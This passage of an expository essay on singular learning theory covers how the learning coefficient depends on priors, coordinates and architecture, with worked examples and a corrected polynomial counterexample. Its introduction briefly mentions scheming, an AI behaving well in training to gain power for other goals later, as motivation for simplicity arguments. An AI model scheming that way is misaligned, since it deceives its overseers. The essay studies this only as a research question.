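# How the learning coefficient of singular learning theory depends on architecture and data

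## What is a learning coefficient, and what is it relative to?

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different parameter settings produce exactly the same behaviour, such as neural networks, mixture models and hidden Markov models. Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed it from the end of the twentieth century using algebraic geometry. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) reviews the main results. The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, a positive rational number that takes the role the number of parameters has in classical statistics. Roughly, a low λ means that a model can come very close to a solution without fixing its parameters very precisely. Neural network researchers use λ to measure how complex a solution is.

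An older measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object on a chosen universal machine (a computer that can run any program). A string of a million zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short loop prints it, while a typical record of a million coin flips has no description much shorter than itself. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine shifts this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. A measure like this would be useful in AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend, because many different goals can lead to the same good behaviour in training. If training tends to yield the simpler of two solutions that fit equally well, ranking goals by simplicity helps predict which one a system ends up with. Some arguments about scheming, where a system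 behaves well in training to gain the power to pursue other goals later, take this form. Anyone who makes such an argument has to state what "simple" means and what it is measured relative to.

### The model, the true distribution and the prior

A parametrised model has d adjustable numbers, w = (w₁, …, w_d), which range over a parameter space. In a neural network these are the weights. The parameter-function map sends each w to the function f(x, w) that the model computes. "Architecture" means the parameter space together with this map. Adding noise of a known kind to the function's output gives a probability distribution p(y|x, w) over outputs y given an input x.

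Before seeing any data, a Bayesian learner has a prior φ(w), which is a distribution over parameter settings w. To get the posterior after n examples, the learner multiplies the prior at each w by the probability that the model at w assigns to those examples, then rescales so that the total is one. The learner keeps this whole distribution instead of picking a single best setting, and the distribution changes as more data arrive.

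Where it moves depends on the source of the data. The true distribution q consists of an input distribution q(x), which fixes how often each input occurs, and a distribution of outputs given inputs, q(y|x). The excess loss K(w) is the average, over data from q, of log q(y|x)/p(y|x, w). Statisticians know this quantity as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model at w. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the model at w matches the truth on the inputs that occur. For a true function f₀ and Gaussian noise of variance one, it is half the mean squared error:

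K(w) = ½ ∫ (f(x, w) − f₀(x))² q(x) dx

The integral is weighted by the input distribution, so errors on inputs that never occur add nothing to K. If some parameter setting gives K = 0, the true distribution is realisable. Otherwise, the theory uses K minus its minimum.

A learning coefficient λ is a property of a statistical model, a true distribution q and a prior taken together, and *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) defines it "for the trio". Watanabe notes that an analyst chooses the model and the prior but does not know q, so the analyst has to estimate λ or derive it for an assumed q.

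### The volume law

Take a small tolerance ε and let V(ε) be the share of the prior that lies on settings with K(w) < ε. As ε goes to zero this share shrinks. If K is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point, the shrinkage follows a single law:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The multiplicity m is a whole number of at least 1, and c is a positive constant. The logarithm varies far more slowly than the power, so λ matters most. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold, and the literature uses both names.

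Three small cases show the law at work. Each has a uniform prior, with every parameter between −1 and 1.

- K = w². The excess loss is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2), so V(ε) = ε^(1/2). Hence λ = 1/2 and m = 1.
- K = w⁴. Now the condition is |w| < ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.
- K = (ab)². The condition is |ab| < ε^(1/2), which picks out a cross-shaped region along the two axes. Integrating gives V(ε) = ε^(1/2) · (1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

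| Excess loss | λ | m | V at ε = 10⁻⁴ | V at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| (ab)² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.056 | 0.0010 |

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) expresses the exponent λ in bits. Picking out a region that holds a share V of the prior takes −log₂ V bits. When m = 1, halving an already small error therefore takes about λ more bits, which is half a bit for w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and one of the paper's authors, accordingly interprets λ as the information needed to refine an almost true parameter. Because λ is a rate, it excludes the bits needed to get near a solution in the first place, which go into the constant c.

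### Regular and singular models

In classical statistics λ depends only on the number of parameters, d. A model is regular if different parameter settings always give different distributions and every small change of the parameters alters the distribution to first order (the Fisher information matrix is positive definite). Linear regression is the standard example. For a realisable truth, K then has one zero, near which it is approximately a quadratic function that rises in all d directions. For small ε, the region K < ε is therefore approximately an ellipsoid whose d axes have lengths proportional to ε^(1/2), so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). This gives λ = d/2 and m = 1, whichever of the model's distributions is the true one. The steepness of K near its zero changes c but does not affect λ.

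Neural networks break these conditions. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input through unchanged, so doubling the weights into the unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function the same. K stays at zero along that direction. Parameters need no precision along such a free direction, so it adds nothing to λ. In a model with two parameters and K = w₁², for example, the coefficient is 1/2, where a regular model would have 1. K can also be flatter than a bowl, like w⁴, or its zeros can cross, like the two axes in (ab)². In all these cases more of the parameter space lies close to the solution, and λ falls below d/2. The essay *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* treats 2λ as an effective dimension, which need not be a whole number (for K = w⁴ it is 1/2).

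Lau and colleagues note that the learning coefficient λ also depends on the true function in singular models, but not in regular ones. Consider the model f(x) = w²x with Gaussian noise and a fixed prior. If the true function is zero, K is proportional to w⁴ and λ = 1/4. If the true function is x/4, K has zeros at w = ½ and w = −½, is approximately quadratic near each, and λ = 1/2.

### Calculating λ

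For a more complicated K, the general method is to change coordinates so that K becomes a product of powers. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on resolution of singularities guarantees that suitable coordinates u exist. In these coordinates, K takes the form u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), and the prior times the volume factor of the coordinate change behaves like u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d). The learning coefficient is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and all the patches needed to cover the solutions. The multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates that reach this minimum in a single patch.

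The bowl K = w₁² + w₂² shows why the volume factor matters. Substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv gives K = u²(1 + v²), and the area element gains a factor |u|, so h = 1. The formula then gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the expected value of d/2 for two parameters.

Resolving singularities by hand is laborious, but two rules often make it unnecessary. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) proves both in a form suited to calculation.

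If K(u, v) = K₁(u) + K₂(v), where u and v are separate groups of parameters with independent priors, then the learning coefficient is λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and the multiplicity is m = m₁ + m₂ − 1. This is because the integral of exp(−nK) splits into a product of two integrals, whose logarithms add. For K = w² + (ab)², this gives λ = 1 and m = 2, whereas a regular model with three parameters has λ = 3/2.

Two losses K₁ and K₂ have the same λ and the same m if they bound each other up to constants, so that c₁K₁ ≤ K₂ ≤ c₂K₁ with c₁ and c₂ positive. This is because the region where K₂ < ε lies between the regions where K₁ < ε/c₂ and K₁ < ε/c₁, and rescaling ε by a constant changes only the constant in front of the volume law. Lin uses this rule to replace the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a sum of squared differences between probabilities, which is a polynomial for many models. If we know only that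 K₁ ≤ c·K₂, then λ₁ ≤ λ₂.

### Free energy

The volume law matters for learning because it controls the free energy. This is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model and prior together assign to the data:

F = −log ∫ p(data | w) φ(w) dw

For large n, Watanabe gives the expansion

F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term of constant order

where L is the average loss of the best parameter on the n examples. A rough calculation shows where the middle terms come from. After n examples, a setting with excess loss K has lost weight by a factor of about exp(−nK) relative to the best one. Settings with K well above 1/n have practically dropped out, and those with K below 1/n remain. Their share of the prior is V(1/n), or about c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1), and minus the logarithm of that share is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant.

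In a regular model the penalty is (d/2) log n, as in the Bayesian information criterion. With two parameters and a million examples, it comes to 13.8. For K = (ab)², with the same number of examples, the two terms together come to about 4.3. λ is called the "learning coefficient" because it also determines how prediction error falls with more data. A Bayesian learner who averages predictions over the posterior has an expected excess prediction error of about λ/n.

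The expansion requires relatively finite variance, a condition that limits how much the loss can vary from example to example near the best parameters. This condition holds whenever the truth is realisable or the model is regular. Lau and colleagues consider it unclear how reasonable the assumption is for networks trained on real data.

### The local coefficient

So far λ has described a whole parameter space. A trained network has one parameter setting w₀, and Lau and colleagues define a local learning coefficient λ(w₀) for it. They take a ball around w₀ small enough that no setting inside has lower loss than w₀, and apply the volume law only within that ball. The global λ is the smallest local coefficient among the settings with the lowest loss, because the region with the smallest exponent comes to hold most of the volume as ε shrinks.

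The local free energy around w₀ has the same expansion, provided that w₀ is at least as degenerate as any equally good setting nearby. If two solutions have equal loss, the nL terms cancel and the posterior odds depend on the difference between their coefficients. For example, K = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ is zero at both w = −1 and w = 1. Near −1 it behaves like 16(w + 1)², so the local coefficient is 1/2. Near 1 it behaves like 4(w − 1)⁴, so the local coefficient is 1/4. The odds in favour of the region around 1 therefore grow in proportion to n^(1/4), and ten thousand times as much data makes them ten times as large. Two settings with K = 0 give the same outputs on every input that occurs, so the coefficients here compare two ways of representing the same behaviour in the parameters. The two settings may still give different outputs on inputs outside the support of the data.

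When two solutions differ in loss, the loss term and the complexity term together determine which has the lower free energy. In an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet describes a loss surface with several local minima. The loss looks like a sum of ten squares near the lowest minimum and a sum of eight near a somewhat higher one, so their local learning coefficients are 5 and 4. Suppose the second solution's loss is higher by 0.01 per example. Ignoring constant terms, it has the lower free energy until 0.01 · n exceeds log n, at about 650 examples. With more data, the posterior concentrates on the first solution, which is more accurate but more complex.

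### Code lengths

Both λ and Kolmogorov complexity can be interpreted in terms of the length of a message. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau et al., 2025) considers a sender who wants to transmit n data points to a receiver. Both already know the architecture, which plays the same role as the universal machine in Kolmogorov complexity. The sender first names a distribution from the model, then sends the data in a code suited to that distribution. To name distributions, the two agree on a finite grid of them, spaced about 1/n apart in Kullback-Leibler divergence, and give shorter names to grid points that occupy more parameter volume. For a realisable truth, the total message is longer than the ideal one by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant, the same terms as in the free energy.

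The two lengths still measure different things. Kolmogorov complexity is the full cost of specifying an object from nothing, whereas λ is the rate at which the cost rises as the sender demands more precision. Lau and colleagues built a model in which they disagree:

f(x, w) = w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x), with w between 0 and 1

Here f₁ is the identity function, which has a very short program, and f₂ is a random lookup table, which does not. The model computes f₁ at w = 1 and f₂ at w = 0. If f₁ is the true function, K grows like (1 − w)² near w = 1, so λ = 1/2. If f₂ is the true function, K grows like w¹⁶ near w = 0, so λ = 1/16. Measured by the learning coefficient, the lookup table is much simpler than the identity function.

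The example shows that a low λ does not in general imply a short program. Its inventors acknowledge that it is weak evidence about neural networks. They call it contrived because the weights of a real network resemble source code more than a dial between two ready-made functions. They leave open whether λ depends less on the choice of model among neural networks.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

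All of these theorems concern a Bayesian posterior in the limit of large data, but developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a single parameter setting step by step. Lau and colleagues state that λ's role in inductive bias, a learner's tendency towards some solutions over others, has a rigorous basis only in the Bayesian case, though they suspect that it carries over to gradient descent. They offer some experimental support from ResNet18, an image classifier they trained on the CIFAR-10 pictures. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum each went with a lower estimated local coefficient and better test accuracy. The true coefficients of such a network are unknown, so only the comparisons between runs are informative. Murfet, speaking to Filan, also calls the step from the Bayesian posterior to gradient descent theoretically unjustified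 for now, and adds that the unknown lower-order terms in the expansion could hide the predicted effects even in small systems.

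## Which changes of coordinates and prior leave the learning coefficient unchanged?

A programmer can write the same model in many ways. One version of the code might store a weight θ directly, while another stores its cube root and cubes it before use. Most rewritings leave λ unchanged. If they all changed it, λ would measure how someone wrote the model rather than how complex the solution is. The exceptions, where λ does change, come from the prior, and they show what an architecture contributes to λ.

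### Smooth changes of coordinates

A model with parameters w can be rewritten in new parameters u, where w = g(u). The learning coefficient λ stays the same if g is a diffeomorphism (a smooth map with a smooth inverse), the parameter space is closed and bounded, and the prior is uniform on w in the original model and uniform on u in the rewritten one.

1. A setting u computes the same function as w = g(u), so the two have the same excess loss. The map g therefore carries the region of u with loss below ε exactly onto the region of w with loss below ε.
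2. In carrying a small region across, g multiplies its volume by a factor J(u), the absolute value of the determinant of the matrix of first derivatives of g.
3. J is continuous, and it is never zero because the inverse of g is smooth. On a closed and bounded space, J therefore lies between two positive constants c₁ and c₂.
4. If V(ε) is the low-loss volume in w and Ṽ(ε) the volume in u, then c₁Ṽ(ε) ≤ V(ε) ≤ c₂Ṽ(ε). A constant factor changes neither the exponent of ε nor the power of the logarithm, so λ and m are the same in both versions.

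For example, let K = w² and w = u + u³, with u between −1 and 1. The Jacobian J = 1 + 3u² lies between 1 and 4. Near zero, K is approximately u², and λ is still 1/2.

Lau and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for the local coefficient. If a map between neighbourhoods of two solutions is infinitely differentiable in both directions and preserves the loss, the two solutions have the same λ(w₀). They point out that this holds only because λ describes a limit. The volume at any fixed ε does change. For example, if w = 2u, every low-loss interval is half as long in u as in w.

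Older measures of simplicity lack this invariance. Many researchers have used the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, to measure how flat the loss is around a solution, on the view that flatter solutions are simpler and generalise better. Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change such measures without changing the function the network computes.

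Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change the sharpness of a solution without changing the function it computes or its local learning coefficient. An example is the network f(x) = a · ReLU(bx), which has one hidden unit, when the true function is ReLU(x) and the inputs are scaled so that ReLU(x)² averages 1. For positive b, K = ½(ab − 1)², so every setting with ab = 1 is a solution. The Hessian at such a setting has eigenvalues a² + b² and 0. The larger eigenvalue is 2 at a = b = 1 and about 100 at a = 10, b = 0.1, so the second setting is about fifty times as sharp by this measure. The local learning coefficient is 1/2 at both.

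Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) note in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that attempts to repair Hessian measures tend to make them invariant only to a limited set of changes, such as those made layer by layer.

### Changes of prior

The same argument covers a change of prior. Suppose that near the solutions one prior density is between c₁ and c₂ times the other, with both constants positive. The shares V(ε) then differ by at most those factors, so λ and m are the same for both priors. A uniform prior and a Gaussian prior on the same bounded space satisfy this condition, because the Gaussian density stays between two positive constants on that space. Lau and colleagues can therefore leave the prior out of their definition of the local coefficient, provided the prior is positive at w₀.

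The constants can still matter a lot in practice. For example, two equally accurate solutions might have local coefficients 1/4 and 3/4, with a Gaussian prior centred on the second. If the first lies ten standard deviations away, its prior density is lower by a factor of e⁵⁰. The advantage from its smaller λ grows like n^(1/2), so making up the difference takes about 10⁴³ examples. The prior therefore determines which solution dominates for any realistic amount of data, even though it changes neither coefficient.

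λ itself changes when the prior density goes to zero or to infinity at the solutions. Take K = w² on the interval from −1 to 1.

| Prior density | V(ε) | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (uniform) | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| \|w\| | ε | 1 |
| ¼ · \|w\|^(−1/2) | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

The prior |w| doubles the penalty λ log n compared with the uniform prior. It also raises λ above d/2, the largest value that a positive prior allows for a realisable truth. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) warns that this can happen with any prior whose density is zero at a model's singularities.

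A prior that vanishes faster than every power of w gives no finite learning coefficient. For example, if the density is proportional to exp(−1/w²), the free energy penalty grows like 2√n instead of log n. The theory excludes this case by requiring the prior to be a positive smooth function times a non-negative analytic one.

A prior can also remove a solution. In the earlier example K = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴, the global λ is 1/4 because of the solution at w = 1. If the prior is zero throughout a neighbourhood of that point, only the solution at w = −1 remains and λ rises to 1/2.

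### Jeffreys' prior

The best-known prior that vanishes at singularities is Jeffreys' prior, whose density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. Statisticians like it because it does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Under a smooth change of parameters, the square root is multiplied by the volume factor J, so computing the prior in u gives the same distribution over functions as computing it in w.

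Watanabe, in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, proves what each kind of prior does when the truth is realisable:

- If the prior is positive everywhere, then 0 < λ ≤ d/2 and m lies between 1 and d.
- If the prior is Jeffreys' prior, then either λ > d/2, or λ = d/2 and m = 1.

For example, in the model f(x) = w²x with zero as the true function, the Fisher information is proportional to w², so Jeffreys' prior is proportional to |w|. K is proportional to w⁴, so the formula (h + 1)/(2k), with h = 1 and k = 2, gives a learning coefficient of 1/2, which equals d/2. A uniform prior on w gives 1/4. Jeffreys' prior is uniform in the slope v = w², so it puts no extra mass near the zero function.

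Watanabe shows that if a network with one hidden layer can represent the true function, Jeffreys' prior gives λ = d/2 and m = 1, even where the Fisher information matrix is degenerate. He also derives an upper bound on λ for positive priors. For a network with 10 inputs, 20 hidden units and one output (d = 240 parameters), and a true function that needs only 5 hidden units, λ is at most 37.5 with a positive prior and 120 with Jeffreys' prior. Since the expected excess prediction error is about λ/n, it is more than three times as large with Jeffreys' prior as with a positive prior. Watanabe concludes that Jeffreys' prior is useful for choosing between models but not for making accurate predictions.

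Jeffreys' prior is not available for every network. At almost every setting of a ReLU network's weights, the weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output, so the determinant of the Fisher information matrix is zero and the formula does not define a prior.

### Writing θ as u³

The model f(x) = θx, with θ between −1 and 1, has K = θ² when the true function is zero and the inputs are suitably scaled. A uniform prior on θ then gives λ = 1/2. Replacing θ with u³, where u also runs from −1 to 1, gives a model that computes the same functions, each for exactly one value of u, but K becomes u⁶.

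There are two natural priors for the new model. An analyst who sees only u might put a fresh uniform prior on it. Then K < ε when |u| < ε^(1/6), and λ = 1/6. Alternatively, the analyst can carry the old prior along, multiplying it by the volume factor 3u². The density on u is then (3/2)u², and the share with K < ε is

∫ (3/2)u² du over |u| < ε^(1/6) = ε^(1/2)

so λ is 1/2 again.

| Parameter | Prior density | K | λ | V at ε = 10⁻⁶ |
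|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 1/2 | θ² | 1/2 | 0.001 |
| u | 1/2 | u⁶ | 1/6 | 0.1 |
| u | (3/2)u² | u⁶ | 1/2 | 0.001 |

The third step of the invariance proof fails for the fresh uniform prior on u. The map θ = u³ is smooth and has an inverse, but the inverse is not smooth at zero, where the volume factor 3u² vanishes. The proof still works at other solutions. For example, if the true function is x/8, the solution is u = 1/2, the volume factor there is 3/4, and λ is 1/2 with either prior. Among the functions the model computes, the uniform prior on u lowers the coefficient only for the zero function.

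A change of coordinates θ = g(u) preserves λ if the prior is transformed with it, even when g is not a diffeomorphism. Watanabe states that the model p(x|θ) with prior π(θ) is equivalent, for Bayesian statistics, to the model p(x|g(u)) with prior π(g(u))|g′(u)|. The resolution of singularities depends on this equivalence because its coordinate changes collapse curves or surfaces to points.

### λ and the prior over functions

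The uniform prior on u is equivalent to a prior on θ with density (1/6)|θ|^(−2/3), which goes to infinity at θ = 0. Writing the weight as a cube therefore has the same effect as keeping θ and concentrating the prior near the zero function.

For any architecture, K(w) depends on w only through the function that the model computes at w, so V(ε) is the probability that a function drawn from the prior over functions that the prior on weights induces has excess loss below ε. Two models with the same prior over functions have the same V(ε) for every ε, and so the same λ and m. They also assign the same marginal likelihood to every dataset. For a Bayesian learner, choosing an architecture and a prior on its weights amounts to choosing a prior over functions.

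The model that Lau and colleagues built from the identity function and a lookup table works in the same way. Setting s = w⁸ turns the model into s · f₁(x) + (1 − s) · f₂(x). A uniform prior on w gives s a density proportional to s^(−7/8), which diverges at s = 0, where the model equals the lookup table f₂. With a uniform prior on s, both functions would have λ = 1/2, so the lookup table's low coefficient comes entirely from the eighth power.

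In real networks, many settings of the weights give the same function. Cullen and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. With two inputs, one output and one hidden unit, the function is v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)². Doubling w₁ and w₂ while dividing v by four leaves it unchanged, so only two of the three directions change the function. Their formula gives λ = 1 at a typical solution, which is half the number of directions that change the function. Adding a second hidden unit raises λ to 3/2. Adding a third gives the network nine weights but leaves λ at 3/2, because the function is a quadratic form in two variables, which has only three coefficients.

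The local coefficient depends on more than the function, because parameter settings that give the same function can have different neighbourhoods in parameter space. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) study this for Turing machines, simple idealised computers whose programs they embed in a continuous parameter space. Two programs that give the same outputs can have different local coefficients. The global λ depends only on the smallest local coefficient, so it does not distinguish between the programs.

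Gradient descent also depends on more than the prior over functions. If we start at θ = 1 and follow the gradient of θ² downhill continuously for ten units of time, θ falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. If we start at u = 1 and follow the gradient of u⁶ for the same time, θ = u³ falls only to about 0.016. The cubed model has more prior mass near the zero function, but gradient descent reaches that function more slowly.

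### Invariance of the estimates

For most large networks nobody can derive λ exactly, so researchers estimate it by sampling. The estimator of Lau and colleagues starts from a trained setting w₀ and takes noisy gradient steps around it, while an extra term pulls the sampler back towards w₀. The samples come approximately from a density proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w₀|²)

where Lₙ is the average loss on the n examples. The inverse temperature β controls how far the sampler spreads, and γ sets the strength of the pull. The estimate is nβ times the amount by which the average loss of the samples exceeds the loss at w₀.

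The pull toward the trained parameter, with strength γ, makes the estimate of the local learning coefficient depend on the coordinates. For example, when K = w², perfect sampling gives an estimate of nβ/(2nβ + γ). With n = 100,000 examples, β = 1/log n and γ = 1, this is within 0.0001 of the true value of 1/2. If we measure the same parameter in units a hundred times smaller, so that w = u/100 and K = u²/10,000, the true coefficient is still 1/2, but the estimate falls to 0.32 with γ = 1 and to 0.009 with γ = 100. Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 for their image classifier and γ = 100 for a small language model. They conjecture that the estimator targets the true local coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but have not proved it.

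The temperature is also an approximation. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) notes that the average log-likelihood of the samples equals the log marginal likelihood at exactly one temperature. Watanabe's method uses β = 1/log n instead, which reproduces the λ log n term but not the term containing m.

According to Lau and colleagues, the step size affects accuracy most. If it is too small, the sampler does not spread out fully in the time available, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors raise the estimate or make the sampler diverge. The sampler can also move to a point with lower loss than w₀, which can make the estimate negative. A stronger pull toward w₀ helps prevent this, but too strong a pull obscures the shape of the loss.

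Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested whether changing coordinates affects the estimated learning coefficient. They multiplied one layer of a small ReLU network by a factor α and divided an adjacent layer by α, which leaves the network's function unchanged. The estimate stayed the same, up to statistical error, as α varied over eight orders of magnitude.

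Furman and Lau had to adjust the sampler to get this result, because rescaling makes the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, and the ordinary sampler would have needed impractically small steps. They set a separate step size for each layer by hand, using the known value of α. In an ordinary trained network the right correction isn't known beforehand, and they note that the sampler would have to learn it. Their experiment is good evidence that the estimator can be invariant to this rescaling, but weaker evidence that standard estimates are. They did not test the wider class of coordinate changes that leave the true λ unchanged, such as those used to resolve singularities.

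Furman and Lau also checked the accuracy of their estimates on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinear step between them. Aoyagi's 2024 formula gives the exact λ for these networks. After tuning the sampler separately for each range of model sizes, they found that the estimates agreed with the formula for models of up to 100 million parameters.

This tuning complicates comparisons between architectures. Lau and colleagues kept the sampler settings fixed within each set of ResNet18 runs they compared. Two architectures may need different step sizes, and a given γ can restrict one more than the other, so a difference between their estimates can come from the sampler as well as from λ.

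## Can one function have different learning coefficients in different architectures?

Writing the weight θ as u³ changed the learning coefficient of the zero function without changing which functions the model could compute. Applying the same substitution to several weights at once can reverse the order of a list of functions ranked by λ. A critic of singular learning theory made the best-known attempt at such an example, but it needs a correction to work.

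### Skalse's polynomials

Neural networks often perform well on new data even when they have enough parameters to fit the training data in many worse ways. One explanation that draws on singular learning theory has three steps: the Bayesian posterior favours solutions with a low λ, a low λ means a simple function, and simple functions predict new data well. Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, rejects the second step. Skalse, an AI safety researcher who had earlier worked on generalisation, argues that nothing in the mathematics ties a low λ to a simple function. As a counterexample he offers a learning machine with 15 parameters that computes polynomials of degree four:

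f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃ · x + θ₄θ₅θ₆ · x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀ · x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅ · x⁴

Skalse supposes a single data point that the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. The constant 1 is intuitively the simplest, but he claims that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because near x⁴ the parameters can move in many directions without changing the function, and in fewer near the constant. The machine would then be biased towards the most complicated of the five solutions.

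### Checking the example

We can test this claim by taking each of the five functions in turn as the true one. We assume that the inputs are bounded and take at least five distinct values, and that every parameter has a uniform prior between −2 and 2. Our calculation uses the two rules that Lin proves and has three steps.

1. The excess loss K is half the average squared value of a polynomial whose coefficients are the errors in the model's coefficients. A polynomial of degree four that is not zero everywhere has at most four roots, so with five distinct inputs K is zero only when all five coefficients are right. K therefore lies between two constant multiples of the sum of the five squared errors, and that sum has the same λ and m.
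2. Each coefficient uses its own parameters, so the five learning coefficients add. The multiplicities add too, less four.
3. If the true value of a coefficient is 0 and the model writes it as a product of k parameters, its squared error is the square of that product. This gives λ = 1/2 and m = k, as (ab)² does for k = 2. If the true value is 1, changing any one factor changes the product to first order, so the squared error behaves like the square of a single parameter. This gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

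Every coefficient contributes 1/2 whether its true value is 0 or 1, so λ = 5/2 for all five functions. Only the multiplicity differs.

| True function | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/2 | 11 |
| x | 5/2 | 10 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 8 |
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 7 |

Skalse's count of directions omits those that come from the coefficients that are zero. Near x⁴, the five parameters whose product is 1 can move in four directions. The coefficients of x, x² and x³ each stay at zero if one of their factors does, which leaves one, two and three factors free, for a total of ten directions. Near the constant 1, θ₁ is fixed, but the other four coefficients leave one, two, three and four factors free, which also makes ten.

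The small remaining difference goes against his conclusion, because a higher multiplicity lowers the free energy and so gives the constant a slight advantage over x⁴. If we draw all 15 parameters at random from the prior, the probability that all the polynomial's coefficients are within 0.001 of their targets is about 120 times as high for the constant 1 as for x⁴. If the single parameter multiplied x⁴ and the product of five parameters were the constant term, the multiplicities would swap and λ would still be 5/2.

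For large n, the machine generalises as well as a simple machine without the extra parameters, although Skalse also expects it to do worse. An ordinary polynomial regression with one parameter for each of the five coefficients is a regular model with λ = 5/2, so both machines have an expected excess prediction error of about 5/(2n). Extending the example to 500,000 parameters, as Skalse suggests, would not make it generalise worse than the simple machine as long as each coefficient remains a product of separate parameters, because each coefficient would still contribute exactly 1/2 to λ.

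In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet describes which parameter settings give the zero function and which give x⁴, and says he is not sure which function has the lower λ. By the same calculation, both have λ = 5/2, with m = 11 for the zero function and m = 7 for x⁴. Murfet adds, correctly, that his argument does not depend on this particular model, since there must be some simple model in which ranking two functions by λ gives a counterintuitive order.

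### A version that works

Products of different parameters do not lower λ below 1/2, but powers of one parameter do. The following model, also worked here, has only five parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ · x⁴ + θ₂³ · x³ + θ₃⁵ · x² + θ₄⁷ · x + θ₅⁹

Each parameter again has a uniform prior between −2 and 2. Suppose a coefficient in the model is parameterized as θ^p. If its true value is 0, the squared error is θ^(2p), which contributes 1/(2p) to λ, just as u⁶ gave 1/6. If its true value is 1, the contribution is 1/2 for every p, because θ^p has a non-zero slope at the solution θ = 1.

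When x⁴ is the true function, the other four coefficients have to be zero, and all four have high powers:

λ = 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/10 + 1/14 + 1/18 = 563/630 ≈ 0.894

When the constant 1 is the true function, the coefficient written as a ninth power has to be 1, and the coefficient of x⁴, which is a plain parameter, has to be 0:

λ = 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/10 + 1/14 + 1/2 = 843/630 ≈ 1.338

This model does what Skalse wanted his to do. The two values swap if the order of the powers is reversed, so that the constant term is a plain parameter and the coefficient of x⁴ is a ninth power.

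| True function | λ with the ninth power on the constant | λ with the ninth power on x⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.338 | 0.894 |
| x | 1.322 | 1.227 |
| x² | 1.294 | 1.294 |
| x³ | 1.227 | 1.322 |
| x⁴ | 0.894 | 1.338 |

Both models can compute every polynomial with coefficients between −2 and 2, and each such polynomial comes from exactly one parameter setting. The models have the same number of parameters and the same kind of prior, and m = 1 throughout. Yet the order of the five functions by learning coefficient in one model is reversed in the other. With a million examples, the penalty λ log n in the first model is about 12.3 when x⁴ is the true function and 18.5 when the constant is. In the second model, the two values are swapped.

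The reversal comes from the prior over functions. In the first model, a random draw of the parameters puts the constant term within 0.001 of zero about 23 per cent of the time, because a ninth power is tiny over much of the parameter's range. It puts the coefficient of x⁴ that close to zero only 0.05 per cent of the time. The prior therefore concentrates on functions with almost no constant term, so a true function without one needs less precision from the parameters. If we replaced the uniform priors on the θs with priors that made each coefficient uniform, every function in the table would have λ = 5/2 in both models.

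The zero function does not always have a low learning coefficient. It has λ ≈ 0.894 in both models, as low as any function in the table, but only because the powers of θ are flat at θ = 0, where they also make the function's coefficients zero. In the one-parameter model f(x) = (1 + θ³)x², the flat point θ = 0 gives x² instead, so x² has λ = 1/6, while the zero function, at θ = −1, has λ = 1/2.

### Width in a linear network

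A ninth power is an artificial choice, so it matters whether ordinary design choices have the same effect. One such choice is width, the number of units in a network's hidden layer. The simplest network in which we can calculate the effect of width is a two-layer linear network, y = BAx plus Gaussian noise. The matrix A maps the inputs to H hidden units, and B maps the hidden units to the outputs. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression, because the product BA can have rank at most H. The rank of a linear map is the number of independent directions in its output. A map of rank 1, for example, computes one weighted sum of the inputs and multiplies a fixed vector by it.

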